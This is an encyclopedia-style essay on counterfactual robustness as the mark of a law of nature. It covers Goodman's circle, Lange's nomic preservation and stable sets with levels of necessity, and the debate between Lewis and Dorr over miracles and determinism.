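# Counterfactual robustness as the mark of a law, in physics and beyond

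## Laws, accidents and counterfactual conditionals

A truth is counterfactually robust if it would still have held had things been different in some respect. Many philosophers take this robustness to be the mark of a law of nature, a truth that holds with natural necessity. For example, like electric charges repel each other, and on this view they would also have done so in countless situations that never came about. A truth that merely happens to hold would have failed in many of those situations. The idea took its modern form in the 1940s, when philosophers were trying to work out the logic of sentences about what would have happened. It has since been applied beyond physics, to the generalizations of biology and economics and to the rules that people make for themselves.

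The usual illustration comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who introduced half of it in a 1947 logic textbook. Presumably no gold cube, anywhere or at any time, is larger than a cubic mile. No cube of uranium-235 is that large either, but only this second truth is a matter of law. Gold could have come together in such a quantity, and the conditions for it just never arose. About fifty kilograms of uranium-235, however, is already enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so a cubic mile of it would blow itself apart well before it could be assembled. Strictly, the laws only make such a cube extremely improbable, as Lange (2009) points out in *Laws and Lawmakers*, though nearly everyone who uses the example ignores this.

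It is hard to say what distinguishes a law such as "no signal travels faster than light" from an accidental truth such as "everyone here is seated". Both sentences are true and have the same grammar. The first concerns the whole universe and the second only one room, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains why this difference in scope does not separate laws from other truths. It is true without restriction that every gold sphere is less than a mile in diameter, yet this is not a law. Galileo's law of free fall seems like the sort of thing that could be a law, even though it concerns only bodies falling on Earth.

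Philosophers call the truth about gold an accident, meaning a truth that does not follow from the laws and logic alone, so that it could have been false without any breach of the laws. An accident in this sense need not be unintended or a coincidence, as it would be in ordinary speech, and it may have a good explanation. Lange asks us to suppose that every apple on the tree in his backyard is now ripe. This is no coincidence, because the same weather and plant hormones acted on all the apples, and the laws of chemistry fixed how fast they ripened. But had the warm weather come a few weeks later, the apples would not yet be ripe, and the laws would have been no different. Any explanation of the ripeness has to include something like the weather, which is itself an accident. Finding the cause of a regularity therefore does not show that it is a law.

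Accidents lack a kind of necessity that laws have. Lange reports that all the families on his block have two children. If a childless family tried to move in, no irresistible force would keep it out, and it would still be childless when it arrived. By contrast, a person who tried to accelerate a body from rest to beyond the speed of light would fail, even with the technology of the twenty-third century. Both claims are about things that did not happen, and the theory of laws became tied to the theory of conditionals because it is difficult to explain the necessity of laws without such claims.

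### Conditionals about what did not happen

A counterfactual conditional has the form "had p been the case, q would have been the case", or p → q for short, where p is the change we imagine. Such a statement cannot be true merely because p is false. Otherwise every counterfactual would be true, including both "had someone struck this match, it would have lit" and "had someone struck this match, it would not have lit".

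Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with a recipe that he adapted from Frank Ramsey. Add the supposition to your stock of beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether q is then true. To get from what a person believes to what is the case, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. On his account p → q is true if q is true in the world where p holds and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. David Lewis, in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973), developed the same idea without assuming that there is always a single closest world. For Lewis, if p is possible at all, then p → q is true when some world with both p and q is closer to ours than any world with p but without q. (He also let the closest worlds contain small violations of the actual laws.)

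Counterfactuals so understood violate some plausible rules of inference. For example, p → r does not always follow from p → q and q → r. In Lange's counterexample, had Socrates been a woman, he would not have been a philosopher, given the customs of ancient Athens. Had he not been a philosopher, he would still have been a man. It does not follow that had he been a woman, he would still have been a man. The closest world in which Socrates is not a philosopher is one where he takes up another trade, and any world in which he is a woman is much further from the actual one. A weaker rule remains valid, in which p → r follows from p → q together with "had p and q both been the case, r would have been". In the Socrates case this extra premise is false, so the rule does not permit the inference.

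Adding to a supposition can make a true conditional false. Stalnaker observes that even if a match would light if someone struck it, it does not follow that it would light if someone soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. Similarly, if a generalization would have held under one change and would have held under another, it does not follow that it would have held under both together. Anyone who claims that laws hold under a wide range of suppositions must therefore also claim that they hold under combinations of those suppositions.

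Whether a counterfactual is true can also depend on the context. W. V. Quine asked what Julius Caesar would have done had he been in command in the Korean War. It is true that he would have used the atomic bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, but that he would have used catapults if it is about his knowledge of weapons. Our interest in the question determines whether we carry Caesar's character or his knowledge over into the imagined situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Quine thought that such pairs cast doubt on the very idea of a systematic analysis. That seems too hasty. Stalnaker compares the case to the word "everyone", which covers different people in different conversations but keeps the same meaning. Similarly, the conversation helps to fix which world counts as closest, while the rule for evaluating the conditional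 stays the same. The facts that vary in the example, Caesar's temper and his education, are both accidents, and the laws of physics are the same in either imagined situation.

### Chisholm, Goodman and the coins

Two papers made counterfactuals central to the study of laws. In 1946, Roderick Chisholm tried to restate conditionals about what would have happened as plain statements about what is the case, and found that he needed to separate the generalizations that license such conditionals from those that do not. Nelson Goodman saw the same need a year later and illustrated it with a well-known example. Suppose that everything in his pocket on VE Day was silver. We would say that if a copper penny from elsewhere had been in the pocket, the generalization would have been false, not that the penny would have been silver. But we do say that a piece of copper to which nobody ever applied a voltage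 would have conducted electricity if someone had. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, still uses the silver coins to show that a generalization must be lawful, not merely true, to support a counterfactual.

Support and robustness are closely related but not identical. A generalization "all Fs are Gs" supports a counterfactual about an object if, had that object been an F, it would have been a G. The generalization is robust under a supposition if it would still have held had the supposition been true. Robustness under the supposition that the object is an F implies support, because if all Fs would still have been Gs, the object would have been a G too. Goodman's penny example fails this condition, as he saw, because putting the penny in the pocket would make the generalization false. But robustness also covers many suppositions that do not involve making something an F. For example, copper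 would still have conducted electricity had Caesar commanded in Korea.

Goodman also connected laws with evidence. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he observed that when one piece of copper conducts electricity, this gives us some reason to think that other pieces do. When one man in a room turns out to be a third son, this gives us no reason to think that the other men there are too. We could establish that they all are only by asking each one. Goodman called a statement lawlike if its instances can make it more credible, as they do for the statement that copper conducts electricity, and a law is then a lawlike statement that is true. He even said that we call a statement a law because we use it for prediction, rather than the other way around.

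Confirmation by instances is connected to support for counterfactuals, but too loosely to pick out the laws. Lange points out that our observations of green emeralds count in favour of the greenness of emeralds nobody will ever dig up, and equally in favour of the claim that, had there been emeralds in his pocket, there would have been something green in it. But even if every law is confirmed by its instances, some accidents are too. The encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific* gives the example of a particular car whose speed is a definite function of the pedal's position. The function is an accident, since a mechanic could change the engine. Yet a driver can apparently confirm it by trying a few positions, and can then say how fast the car would have gone at others.

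### Goodman's circle

Goodman's example is a match that was never struck but would have lit if it had been. The laws alone do not guarantee that a struck match will light, because the match also has to be dry and well made, and there has to be oxygen. So Goodman proposed, roughly, that a counterfactual is true if the supposition, together with the laws and some suitable set of true background facts, leads to the consequent. The problem he is best known for is how to specify which facts are suitable.

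When we suppose that someone struck the match, we cannot also assume every actual fact, because one of those facts is that nobody struck it. Admitting only facts compatible with the supposition is not enough. The match did not light, and we would have to admit this fact, since a match could be struck and still not light. But if someone strikes a well-made match in the presence of oxygen and it does not light, the laws of chemistry imply that it was not dry. We would then wrongly conclude that had someone struck the match, it would have been wet. Other facts cause trouble only in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes mention a dark room in which I strike no match. The fact that the room is dark is compatible with my striking one, and so is the fact that the room is dark only if I did not. Together they entail that I did not.

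Goodman tried to block such results by adding that no other suitable set of facts may lead to the opposite conclusion. William Parry found in 1957 that this makes things worse, and Chateaubriand (2011) states the objection precisely. Since nobody struck the match, it is true that either nobody struck it or it did not light. This disjunction is compatible with striking, and together with striking it entails that the match did not light. A background fact of this kind is always available, except where striking guarantees lighting by law or lighting guarantees striking, so Goodman's added condition makes almost every counterfactual we ordinarily accept false.

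When we suppose that a dry, unlit match had been struck, we want to hold fixed its dryness but not its failure to light, because if someone had struck it, it would still have been dry but would not have remained unlit. Goodman called the facts we may hold fixed cotenable with the supposition. But this explanation of cotenability uses counterfactuals, so to find out whether one counterfactual is true, we must first find out whether others are, and for those we need others again. Defining laws by the counterfactuals they support introduces a further circle, because Goodman's account of counterfactuals uses laws, and he saw no obvious way to identify laws except as the generalizations that support counterfactuals.

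The difficulty remains if we appeal to closest worlds. Stalnaker acknowledged that asking how to rank worlds by closeness reformulates the problem of choosing among the possible verdicts. If a world counts as close partly because it obeys our laws, we need to know the laws before we can rank the worlds.

The circle is a problem for a reduction that explains counterfactuals by means of laws, and laws by means of plain facts about what happens. It is less clear that it undermines the use of counterfactuals as a mark of laws. As Lange remarks, small children have little trouble deciding whether certain counterfactuals are true, and Lavoisier discovered that a person who was standing up and moving about would have consumed less oxygen had she been sitting quietly. Neither the children nor Lavoisier had a theory of cotenability. We can often tell which counterfactuals are true, and we can legitimately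 use that knowledge to sort laws from accidents, as long as we do not claim that doing so defines either in more basic terms.

### What "support" means

In *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, Maudlin (2007) distinguishes two things philosophers may mean when they say that laws support counterfactuals. The first is a claim about belief, that a person who accepts it as a law that all Fs are Gs will generally also accept that, had some object been an F, it would have been a G. The second is a claim about the world, that the law is a part of nature and makes the counterfactual true.

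Someone could accept the claim about belief but reject the claim about the world by holding that counterfactuals are neither true nor false, which leaves nothing for laws to make true. Maudlin therefore concludes that if we want counterfactuals to have truth values, we must count laws among the things the world contains. Otherwise, we still have to explain why people who accept a law assert these conditionals and not others.

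Goodman's analysis of the match includes laws among the conditions under which a counterfactual is true, while his account of what a law is appeals to what people are prepared to predict. Stalnaker suggested, more simply, that laws support counterfactuals because they entail them. Perhaps the law about ravens is that anything, if it were a raven, would be black, and "if this dove were a raven, it would be black" is an instance of it. This explains the support, but it makes the counterfactual part of the law, so nobody could know the law without already knowing what would be true of the dove. Lange goes further and reverses the order of explanation, holding that facts about what would have happened make the laws laws.

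Using robustness as a test requires only the claim about belief, and even that claim has exceptions. Maudlin says that someone who takes the conductivity of copper to be a law will accept, in a wide variety of circumstances, that an untested piece would have conducted. But he calls such inferences notoriously fragile, and says that in many cases a counterfactual seems to have no definite truth value even though nobody disputes the laws.

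## Stating the criterion without circularity

The simplest way to turn robustness into a test is to say that laws hold under more suppositions than accidents do. On this view, a law would still have held in every situation in which a given accident would, and in some others as well. Lange refutes this with the example of some electrical wires lying on a table, all of them copper. It is an accident that they are all copper, and it is a law that copper conducts electricity. Had copper been an insulator, the wires would have been useless for carrying current, because they would still have been copper. Here the accident holds and the law fails. (In some conversations we might say instead that the wires would have been of another metal, but a single context in which they stay copper is enough for a counterexample.)

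The supposition need not concern the accident. In *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, Lange (1999) imagines that Bill Clinton puts only dimes in a certain pocket. If someone had asked him to put a quarter there, and a body on Jupiter had accelerated the year before with no net force on it, Newton's first law would have been false, but Clinton would still have refused the quarter.

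Some accidents are also very robust, such as the regularity linking the position of a car's pedal to the car's motion. Lange takes his version, which concerns acceleration on a dry, flat road, from a 1944 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, and says that he relied on the regularity when teaching his daughter to drive. He knew that it would still have held if she had pressed the pedal a little further. It would also have held if he had worn an orange shirt that day, or if any number of other unrelated things had been different. We cannot defend the simple view by counting suppositions, because the accident and the law would each hold under infinitely many.

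### Nomic preservation

The suppositions about insulating copper and about the body on Jupiter both contradict a law. If we set such suppositions aside, the difference between laws and accidents reappears. The pedal regularity might have failed had the engine had six cylinders instead of four, and a six-cylinder engine breaks no law. This leads to the principle that Lange calls nomic preservation:

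> m is a law if and only if, in every context, p → m is true for every supposition p that is consistent with all the laws taken together.

Chisholm, Goodman and many later philosophers have held some version of this principle, and it fits how scientists reason about situations that never arose. In *Many Skies* (2005), for example, the astronomer Arthur Upgren considers what the world would have been like if the solar system had been different, such as if it lay inside a star cluster. He rearranges the heavenly bodies but keeps the laws of physics the same.

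The principle mentions the laws "taken together" because a supposition can contradict two laws jointly without contradicting either alone. For example, "Either some like charges attract or energy is not always conserved" is consistent with the law that like charges repel, and with the law that energy is conserved. But we cannot expect both laws to hold under the supposition that at least one of them is false.

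The criterion refers to contexts because only some suppositions are relevant in a given conversation. When emergency physicians discuss whether a crash victim might have lived, they consider what would have happened if the ambulance had come sooner, but not if the human aorta were made of steel. In that conversation a conditional about steel aortas may be neither true nor false, and this should not count against any law. (Lange has used the same idea to say what a law of a particular science, such as island biogeography, would be.) An accident, though, can hold under every supposition that is relevant to one conversation. If Lange drives from Chapel Hill to Myrtle Beach and arrives half an hour late, he and his host may ask whether he would have been on time if he had left earlier or taken another road. They take for granted where the towns are and where the highways run. But in a conversation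 about astronomy, it is relevant to ask what would have happened if the Earth had been only 40 million miles from the sun. There would have been no people to build the highways. A law has to hold under the relevant suppositions in every context, so the route of a highway is not a law.

Suppositions about what is a law cause a further problem. Supposing that energy conservation had not been a law is logically consistent with energy being conserved by accident. But if no law had required it, energy might well not have been conserved. The same problem arises if we imagine an extra law. Lange suggests that if it had been a law that no gold object exceeds a cubic mile, the law of thermal expansion might have failed, because a piece of gold just under the limit could not have expanded when heated. He therefore restricts the principle to what he later calls sub-nomic claims, whose truth does not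 depend on which truths are laws. "Like charges repel" is sub-nomic, while "it is a law that like charges repel" is not. From here on, the letters p, q, m and so on stand only for sub-nomic claims.

### Three complaints

Lange accepts nomic preservation but does not think it explains what is special about the relation between laws and counterfactuals. He makes three connected complaints.

One problem with nomic preservation is that half of it is trivial. The principle implies that "every gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile" is not a law, because it would have been false under some supposition consistent with the laws. But we can find such a supposition without thinking about gold, since "there is a gold cube larger than a cubic mile" is one. Every accident fails in this way under its own denial. We would have expected an accident to fail under a supposition that is at least consistent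 with it.

The principle is also circular, because it uses the laws to select the suppositions and then uses the suppositions to select the laws. This differs from Goodman's circle, which concerned how to tell whether a counterfactual is true. Even with a complete list of the true counterfactuals, we could not use nomic preservation to identify the laws, because we would first need to know which suppositions are consistent with the laws.

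Lastly, the choice of suppositions seems arbitrary. We could just as well collect the truths that would still have held under every supposition consistent with George Washington having been the first president of the United States. These truths are also robust under a range of suppositions, but nobody thinks they have any special explanatory power. One might reply that the range picked out by the laws matters more because scientists care about what is physically possible. Lange (1999), in *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?*, answers that this reasoning is circular, because the laws matter only because they hold throughout the range, and the range matters only because the laws define it.

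The complaint about arbitrariness seems the most serious of the three. In *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, Lange objects that nothing makes the range specified by the laws better than Washington's. He accepts using the laws to specify the range, since counterfactuals may be true because of the laws and not the other way round. The circularity matters more for the view in his 2009 book, on which the counterfactuals are more basic than the laws.

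### Stability

Lange's solution is to treat every set of truths the way nomic preservation treats the laws. A set is stable if all its members would still have held under every supposition consistent with that set, rather than every supposition consistent with the laws.

The exact definition uses conditionals with "might". Let p ◇→ q mean "had p been the case, q might have been the case". Let Γ be a non-empty set of sub-nomic truths that contains every sub-nomic claim that follows from its members. Then Lange calls Γ stable if and only if, for every member m, in every context, and for any suppositions p, q, r and so on that are each consistent with Γ, all of the following are true:

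- not (p ◇→ not-m)
- not (q ◇→ (p ◇→ not-m))
- not (r ◇→ (q ◇→ (p ◇→ not-m))), and so on without end.

In words, there is no supposition among these under which m might have been false, and that would still have been so under any other of them, however many we nest.

Lange uses "might" to rule out a trivial way of passing the test. Some suppositions are so strange that, in certain conversations, we may be willing to draw contradictory conclusions from them. For example, had an object been entirely rubber and also entirely copper, perhaps it would both have conducted electricity and not have conducted it. If both m and not-m would have been true, then m would still have held, but this is not what anyone means by robustness. Denying that m might have been false excludes this case, because it implies that m would have held and that not-m would not have.

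The criterion includes counterfactuals nested inside other counterfactuals because a set could otherwise pass by luck. Its members might all hold under every single supposition consistent with the set, but only because of how things happen to be, so that the set would have lost this robustness had things been different in some way. Scientists use nested counterfactuals, though they look artificial. In Lange's example, had a chamber been completely evacuated, then had a few molecules of carbon dioxide been present, they would have travelled a long way between collisions. This differs from "had the chamber been completely evacuated and had a few molecules been present", which contradicts itself. Nesting also shows that some regularities are accidental. All hurricanes in the northern hemisphere rotate counterclockwise, but had the Earth rotated westward, then had there been hurricanes in the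 northern hemisphere now, they would have rotated clockwise.

Because the definition includes nested conditionals, it also follows that the laws would still have been laws. Suppose that Γ is stable and that q is consistent with it. According to the nested conditionals that begin with q, the conditionals inside them would still have been true had q been true. Those inner conditionals are the ones that make Γ stable, so Γ would still have been stable. We assume this when we ask what the seasons would have been like had the Earth's axis lain almost in the plane of its orbit, as that of Uranus does. We work out the answer from the actual laws and take it for granted that they would still have been laws.

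The definition still relies on logical consistency, which may seem to assume one kind of necessity without examining it. Lange (2005), in *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Concepts of Logical Truth and Necessity*, offers a version that avoids this. A set of truths is stable if each member would still have held, in every context, under every supposition whose negation is not in the set. He argues that exactly the same sets qualify under both definitions.

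The set of all sub-nomic truths is trivially stable. Any false supposition contradicts some member of the set, which leaves only true suppositions to consider, and on most theories of counterfactuals p → m is automatically true when p and m are both true. (Lange doubts this principle for a world with irreducible chances, but nothing here depends on it.) Lange's criterion is therefore that m is a law if and only if it belongs to a stable set that does not contain every sub-nomic truth.

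This formulation does not mention laws or favour any range of suppositions in advance. It applies the same test to the truths about Washington as to the laws, and the truths about Washington fail. If Washington had refused to be a candidate, he might not have become the first president, although refusing is logically consistent with becoming the first president.

### How an accident drags in everything else

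Lange claims that no set containing an accident is stable unless it contains every sub-nomic truth. One set containing an accident consists of "every gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile" and its logical consequences. We can't test its stability by supposing that there is a larger cube, because that contradicts the set. But we can suppose that Bill Gates wanted a larger cube built, which is consistent with there being none. Had he wanted one, there might have been one (though Lange admits in a note that Gates could not afford it), so the set is unstable.

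We can try to repair the set by adding the truth that Bill Gates never wants such a cube. The supposition that he wants one then contradicts the set, so we no longer have to consider it. But had Melinda Gates, his wife at the time, wanted to own a large gold cube, Bill would have wanted one built. So the set is still unstable, and we need to add that Melinda never wants one either. We then have to consider whatever might have made her want one, and the same problem arises with each truth we add.

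The same happens with the pedal regularity. It might not have held if the engine had been different, so we add a description of the engine. But the engine might have been different if the factory had been different, so we add a description of the factory.

These examples do not show that the process never stops short of the whole truth. Perhaps a large enough set of facts about gold, the Gateses and their circumstances would be stable. Lange has a general argument that it would not be. Let Γ be a set that contains an accident a and omits an unrelated accident b, and consider this supposition:

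> Either a is false or b is false.

The supposition that a or b is false is consistent with Γ. Otherwise Γ would entail both a and b, and since Γ contains its own consequences, it would contain b, which it does not. So if Γ is stable, then in every context, had a or b been false, a would still have held and b would have been false.

It is hard to believe that a always has this priority. Let a be the pedal regularity for Smith's racing car, and let b be the truth that Jones is not wearing an orange shirt. If either the regularity had failed or Jones had worn an orange shirt, which of these would have happened depends on the context. If we are discussing how Smith would do anything to go faster, the regularity would have failed, because Smith would have had the car altered and a change to Jones's shirt would not have helped. If we are discussing how perfectly Smith has tuned the car, and how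 he would let nobody touch it, Jones would have worn orange. Since a fails in the first context, Γ is unstable. The only way to remove the threat is to add b to Γ. But b was an arbitrary accident outside Γ, so we have to add every other such accident too.

This argument is not a strict proof. It depends on the judgement that, for any set of this kind, we can find an accident inside the set, another outside it, and a context in which it is not true that the one inside would still have held had either been false. Lange tests this judgement with a very robust accident, "at some time in the history of the universe there is some matter", which would have held under almost any supposition one can think of. He pairs it with the truth that the universe does not contain enough energy to have collapsed again in much less than 15 billion years. There seems to be no reason to insist that, in every context,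 there would still have been matter had either of these been false. Lange grants in his book that a set containing an accident could conceivably pass every test with a single supposition by a fluke, and he relies on the nested conditionals to exclude such a set.

The argument must not work equally well against the laws. If a is a law and b an accident, a must still hold in every context when we suppose that one of them is false. Lange supports this with an example. His family ate at home last night. If they had eaten either at the Chinese Noodle Restaurant in Chapel Hill, where they live, or at the McDonald's in Istanbul, they would have eaten in Chapel Hill. Breaking the law of gravity is even more outlandish than dining in Istanbul. So if they had either eaten at the Chinese Noodle Restaurant or broken the law of gravity, they would have eaten at the restaurant.

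But the example shows little unless we can say why breaking a law is more outlandish than going to Istanbul. Lange answers that whatever is possible is closer to actuality than whatever is impossible, and that the laws have their own kind of necessity. He concedes that someone who rejects nomic preservation will not accept this. The reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks he never adequately argues that a law always takes priority over an accident.

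We may also need beliefs about the laws to judge which counterfactuals are true. When we judge that there might have been a huge gold cube had Gates wanted one, we may be relying on our belief that the absence of such cubes is an accident. Lange replies that he is not using counterfactuals to discover whether a particular truth is a law. He starts from our beliefs about which truths are laws and which counterfactuals are true, and looks for the relation between the two. A proposed relation can still fail to fit those beliefs, as the simple view did in the case of the copper wires. This reply seems right, but it limits what Lange has achieved. His definition of stability is not circular, but someone with no idea what the laws are might often be unable to apply it.

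### Why stable sets fit inside one another

The laws and the truths of logic both form stable sets, and there may be others. Lange proves that of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. His proof is much more rigorous than the argument against accidents, because it does not depend on judgements about examples.

Suppose for contradiction that Γ and Σ are both stable and neither contains the other. Then some truth t belongs to Γ but not to Σ, and some truth s belongs to Σ but not to Γ. Consider the supposition "either s is false or t is false".

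1. The supposition is consistent with Γ. Since Γ contains all its own consequences and does not contain s, it does not entail s. So it is consistent with the falsity of s, and therefore with "either s is false or t is false".
2. Since Γ is stable, t would still have been true under this supposition. But then s would have been false, because one of the two has to be.
3. By the reasoning of step 1, with the sets exchanged, the supposition is also consistent with Σ, which does not contain t.
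4. Since Σ is stable, it is not the case that s would have been false under this supposition, or even that it might have been.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so there cannot be two such sets. Step 4 uses the "might" clause. Without it, we could conclude only that s would have been true and would also have been false, which some people may accept if the supposition is odd enough.

### Levels of law

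Stable sets are nested, so any stable set of laws smaller than the set of all laws forms a distinct level. Most smaller sets of laws are not stable. Coulomb's law, for example, gives the electrostatic force between two charges at rest. A set containing only the truths of logic and the part of this law that concerns times after today is not stable. The supposition that charges violated Coulomb's law yesterday is consistent with this set. But if they had violated it, Coulomb's law would not have been a law, and nothing would have made charges obey it tomorrow.

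Some selections are more promising. In 1917 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest asked what would have happened to the planets if gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. For a planet with a given angular momentum, the inward acceleration needed for a circular orbit also falls off with the cube of the distance. Under actual gravity, a planet that drifts outwards is pulled more strongly than a circular orbit at its new distance requires, and one that drifts inwards is pulled less strongly, so both return. Under inverse-cube gravity, the pull and the requirement would change at the same rate, so nothing would bring back a planet nudged off its circular orbit, and it would eventually hit the sun or escape.

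This calculation changes the law of gravity but uses Newton's second law, F = ma, to get from the force to the motion. Ehrenfest took for granted that the second law would still have held if the force law had been different. George Airy had done the same in 1830, when he worked out how bodies would move under various imaginary forces. Physicists often treat the conservation of energy and momentum the same way, and Eugene Wigner wrote that the validity of the conservation laws goes beyond that of any special theory of gravity or electromagnetism. Einstein originally derived the Lorentz transformations of special relativity, which relate measurements made by observers in relative motion, from a principle about light. But physicists commonly say that the transformations would still have held if photons had mass, in which case light would not have travelled at the speed that appears in the equations.

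Lange therefore suggests the following sequence of stable sets, each of which contains the one before:

1. the truths of logic, mathematics and meaning, and others that hold with the same strict necessity;
2. all of these plus the fundamental law of dynamics, the law for combining forces, the conservation laws and the Lorentz transformations;
3. all the laws, including those for particular forces and kinds of particle;
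4. perhaps all sub-nomic truths.

The supposition of inverse-cube gravity contradicts a force law, so it tests the smaller set of laws that leaves out the force laws, rather than the set of all laws. The smaller set has to hold under a wider range of suppositions, and in this sense the dynamical and conservation laws are more deeply entrenched than the force laws.

The historical cases are good evidence that physicists reason as if there were such a level, but they do not establish that the set is stable. For that, its members would have to hold in every context and under every supposition consistent with them. In his earlier paper, Lange was more cautious and left it to scientists to find out whether there is more than one level. He described a simple universe to show that there could be. It contains only X-ons and Y-ons, which differ in charge and obey Coulomb's law and Newton's laws of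 motion. We can stipulate that Coulomb's law would still have held if the Y-ons had had a different charge, and that Newton's laws would still have held if the electric force had been an inverse-cube force. If the corresponding sets are stable, that universe has three levels of law: Newton's laws, then Coulomb's law, then the laws that specify the charges.

### Necessity

Lange uses this structure to explain what it means for laws to be necessary. He thinks that the laws are laws because they are necessary, so he needs an account of necessity that does not start from them. Philosophers often define a naturally necessary truth as one that follows from the laws. Lange objects that this definition makes the laws trivially necessary, since any set of truths follows from itself. We could equally define a "Washington necessity" as whatever follows from the facts about Washington's presidency.

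Lange proposes that for each kind of necessity, the truths that have it form a stable set, and that every stable set except the set of all truths corresponds to a kind of necessity. A stable set holds under every supposition consistent with it. No set can be expected to hold under a supposition that contradicts it, so a stable set is as robust as logically possible. This gives a definite meaning to the idea that a necessary truth would have held no matter what.

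He also argues for the connection from the principle that whatever might have happened, had something possible happened, is itself possible. Suppose the necessary truths of some kind formed an unstable set. Then one of them, m, might have been false had some p consistent with all of them been true. Since p is consistent with all the necessary truths, it is possible, and since m is necessary, its falsity is impossible. So something impossible might have happened had something possible happened, which violates the principle.

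This separates natural necessity from the looser kind we mean when we say that a certain box cannot hold more than six ounces of prunes. If prunes had been as dense as lead, the box would have held more. So if the limit were really necessary, Lange's principle would require it to be necessary that prunes are not that dense. But the density of prunes depends on how people have bred plums, so the history of plum growing would have to be necessary too. As with the gold cubes, we would end up having to count every fact that matters to the conversation as necessary. The law that nobody can ship the prunes faster than light does not require any facts about plums to be necessary.

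The account also allows laws to be necessary, but less so than the truths of logic. Both form stable sets, but the set of logical truths is smaller and holds under more suppositions, including many that contradict the laws. Of any two stable sets, one always contains the other, so the kinds of necessity they define can be ranked by strength. If the dynamical and conservation laws form a stable set of their own, they have a stronger kind of necessity than the force laws. An accident has no necessity, however robust it is, because it does not belong to any stable set smaller than the set of all truths. Lange therefore regards the difference between laws and accidents as one of kind, not degree.

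On this view no law is necessary by itself, because the other members of its set help determine which suppositions it has to hold under. Lange's example is a formula that Oliver Heaviside derived in 1888 for the force between a stationary charge and one moving past it at speed v. The formula contains the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. If v is greater than c, this factor is the square root of a negative number, and the formula gives an imaginary force. So it is doubtful that the formula would have held if a charged body had moved faster than light. If it is nevertheless a law for all speeds, another law has to exclude that supposition. When Heaviside asked what would happen at such speeds, the physicist G. F. FitzGerald replied by asking whether they were possible. Another physicist, G. F. C. Searle, concluded that they seemed not to be, several years before Einstein published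 the theory of relativity.

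## Cases in which a law seems to give way

Nomic preservation and Lange's definition of stability both require the laws to hold under every supposition consistent with them, in every context, so a single exception would refute either. If the laws of nature are deterministic, almost any supposition about daily life seems to provide one.

### The button Nixon did not press

Laws are deterministic if, together with a complete description of some early stretch of history, they entail everything that happens. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, imagines a reader who could have blinked once more than she did while reading a sentence. It is natural to think both that the distant past would have been exactly the same if she had, and that the laws would still have held. But in a deterministic world the past and the laws together entail that she did not blink that extra time, so if she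 had, they could not both have been the same.

If someone in a deterministic world had chosen differently, would the past have been exactly the same, and would the laws still have held? In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) finds that the answer to both is yes when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of her choice. Anyone who accepts both answers in a single context must deny that whatever follows from them together would also have been true. Most philosophers are unwilling to deny this, so they have to say that either the past would have been different or a law would have failed.

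In a 1979 paper, David Lewis considered what would have happened if Richard Nixon had pressed a certain button. On his account, history would have run exactly as it did until shortly before Nixon pressed it. Then a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred, probably in Nixon's brain, and events would have followed the laws again from there, leading him to press the button. Lewis called such a violation a miracle, but only relative to our laws. If it had occurred, the generalization it breaks would have been false, and so would not have been a law.

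If Lewis is right, some law would have been false had Nixon pressed the button. This contradicts nomic preservation, because his pressing it is consistent with all the laws, since he could have pressed it lawfully under different initial conditions. Nomic preservation therefore implies that the supposed law is not a law. The same reasoning applies to an extra blink or any other small change. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, conclude that if Lewis is right and the world is deterministic, Lange's theory implies that there are no laws at all. They add that determinism is a live possibility, because two popular interpretations of quantum mechanics, the many-worlds and the Bohmian, are deterministic.

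Lewis had good reasons for keeping the past. We constantly rely on past facts when we judge counterfactuals. In one of Dorr's examples, if John had forgotten his breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. That is true only if John would still have eaten his earlier breakfasts. Lewis also doubted that a lawful alternative could stay close to actual history. Small differences between two deterministic worlds tend to grow, so a past that lawfully led to someone pressing the button might have had to be very different from ours.

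However, his view has odd consequences. Lange asks why, if Lewis is right, nobody ever says that the laws would have been different had someone asked a favour. He also borrows an example from baseball. Had the ball been hit three feet higher, the outfielder would not have caught it. But if a law would have been broken, gravity might have been weaker, and he might have jumped higher. (Lewis denied that one violation would bring others with it.)

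Dorr's example concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. Even one tiny exception would have made him wrong, because he claimed that the law has none. The view would also let Frank console himself for any foolish act by thinking that his life's work would have been wrong if he had not done it. It would even give him a reason to keep doing foolish things. If he always buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, he can expect to buy them again, and so he can expect that if he did not buy them, his law would be false.

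### A slightly different past

Dorr thinks that if Nixon had pressed the button, the laws would still have held, but the past would have been different all the way back. Until shortly before the pressing, it would have differed only in microscopic details that nobody would have noticed, so John's earlier breakfasts would still have taken place.

To answer Lewis's doubt, Dorr has to show that there are lawful histories of this kind. In our best deterministic theories, the state of the world at any time depends continuously on its initial state. So if the past is finite, we can keep a lawful alternative as close to actual history as we like, for as long as we like, by choosing an initial state close enough to the actual one. But small differences also grow quickly, as Lewis himself observed, so histories that have been almost identical up to a given moment can diverge widely just afterwards.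 For each number on a roulette wheel, for example, there is a lawful history that closely matches ours until the spin and in which the ball then lands on that number. Dorr expects the same of the firing of neurons, which would be enough for Nixon to press the button in some of these histories.

The second part relies on a conjecture from statistical mechanics. Roughly, given the world's present large-scale state, its large-scale future is approximately independent, in probability, of its large-scale past. Nobody has proved this, and Dorr does not expect a proof soon even for a simple model. His main evidence is that physicists rely on such assumptions to derive equations that have turned out to be extremely accurate.

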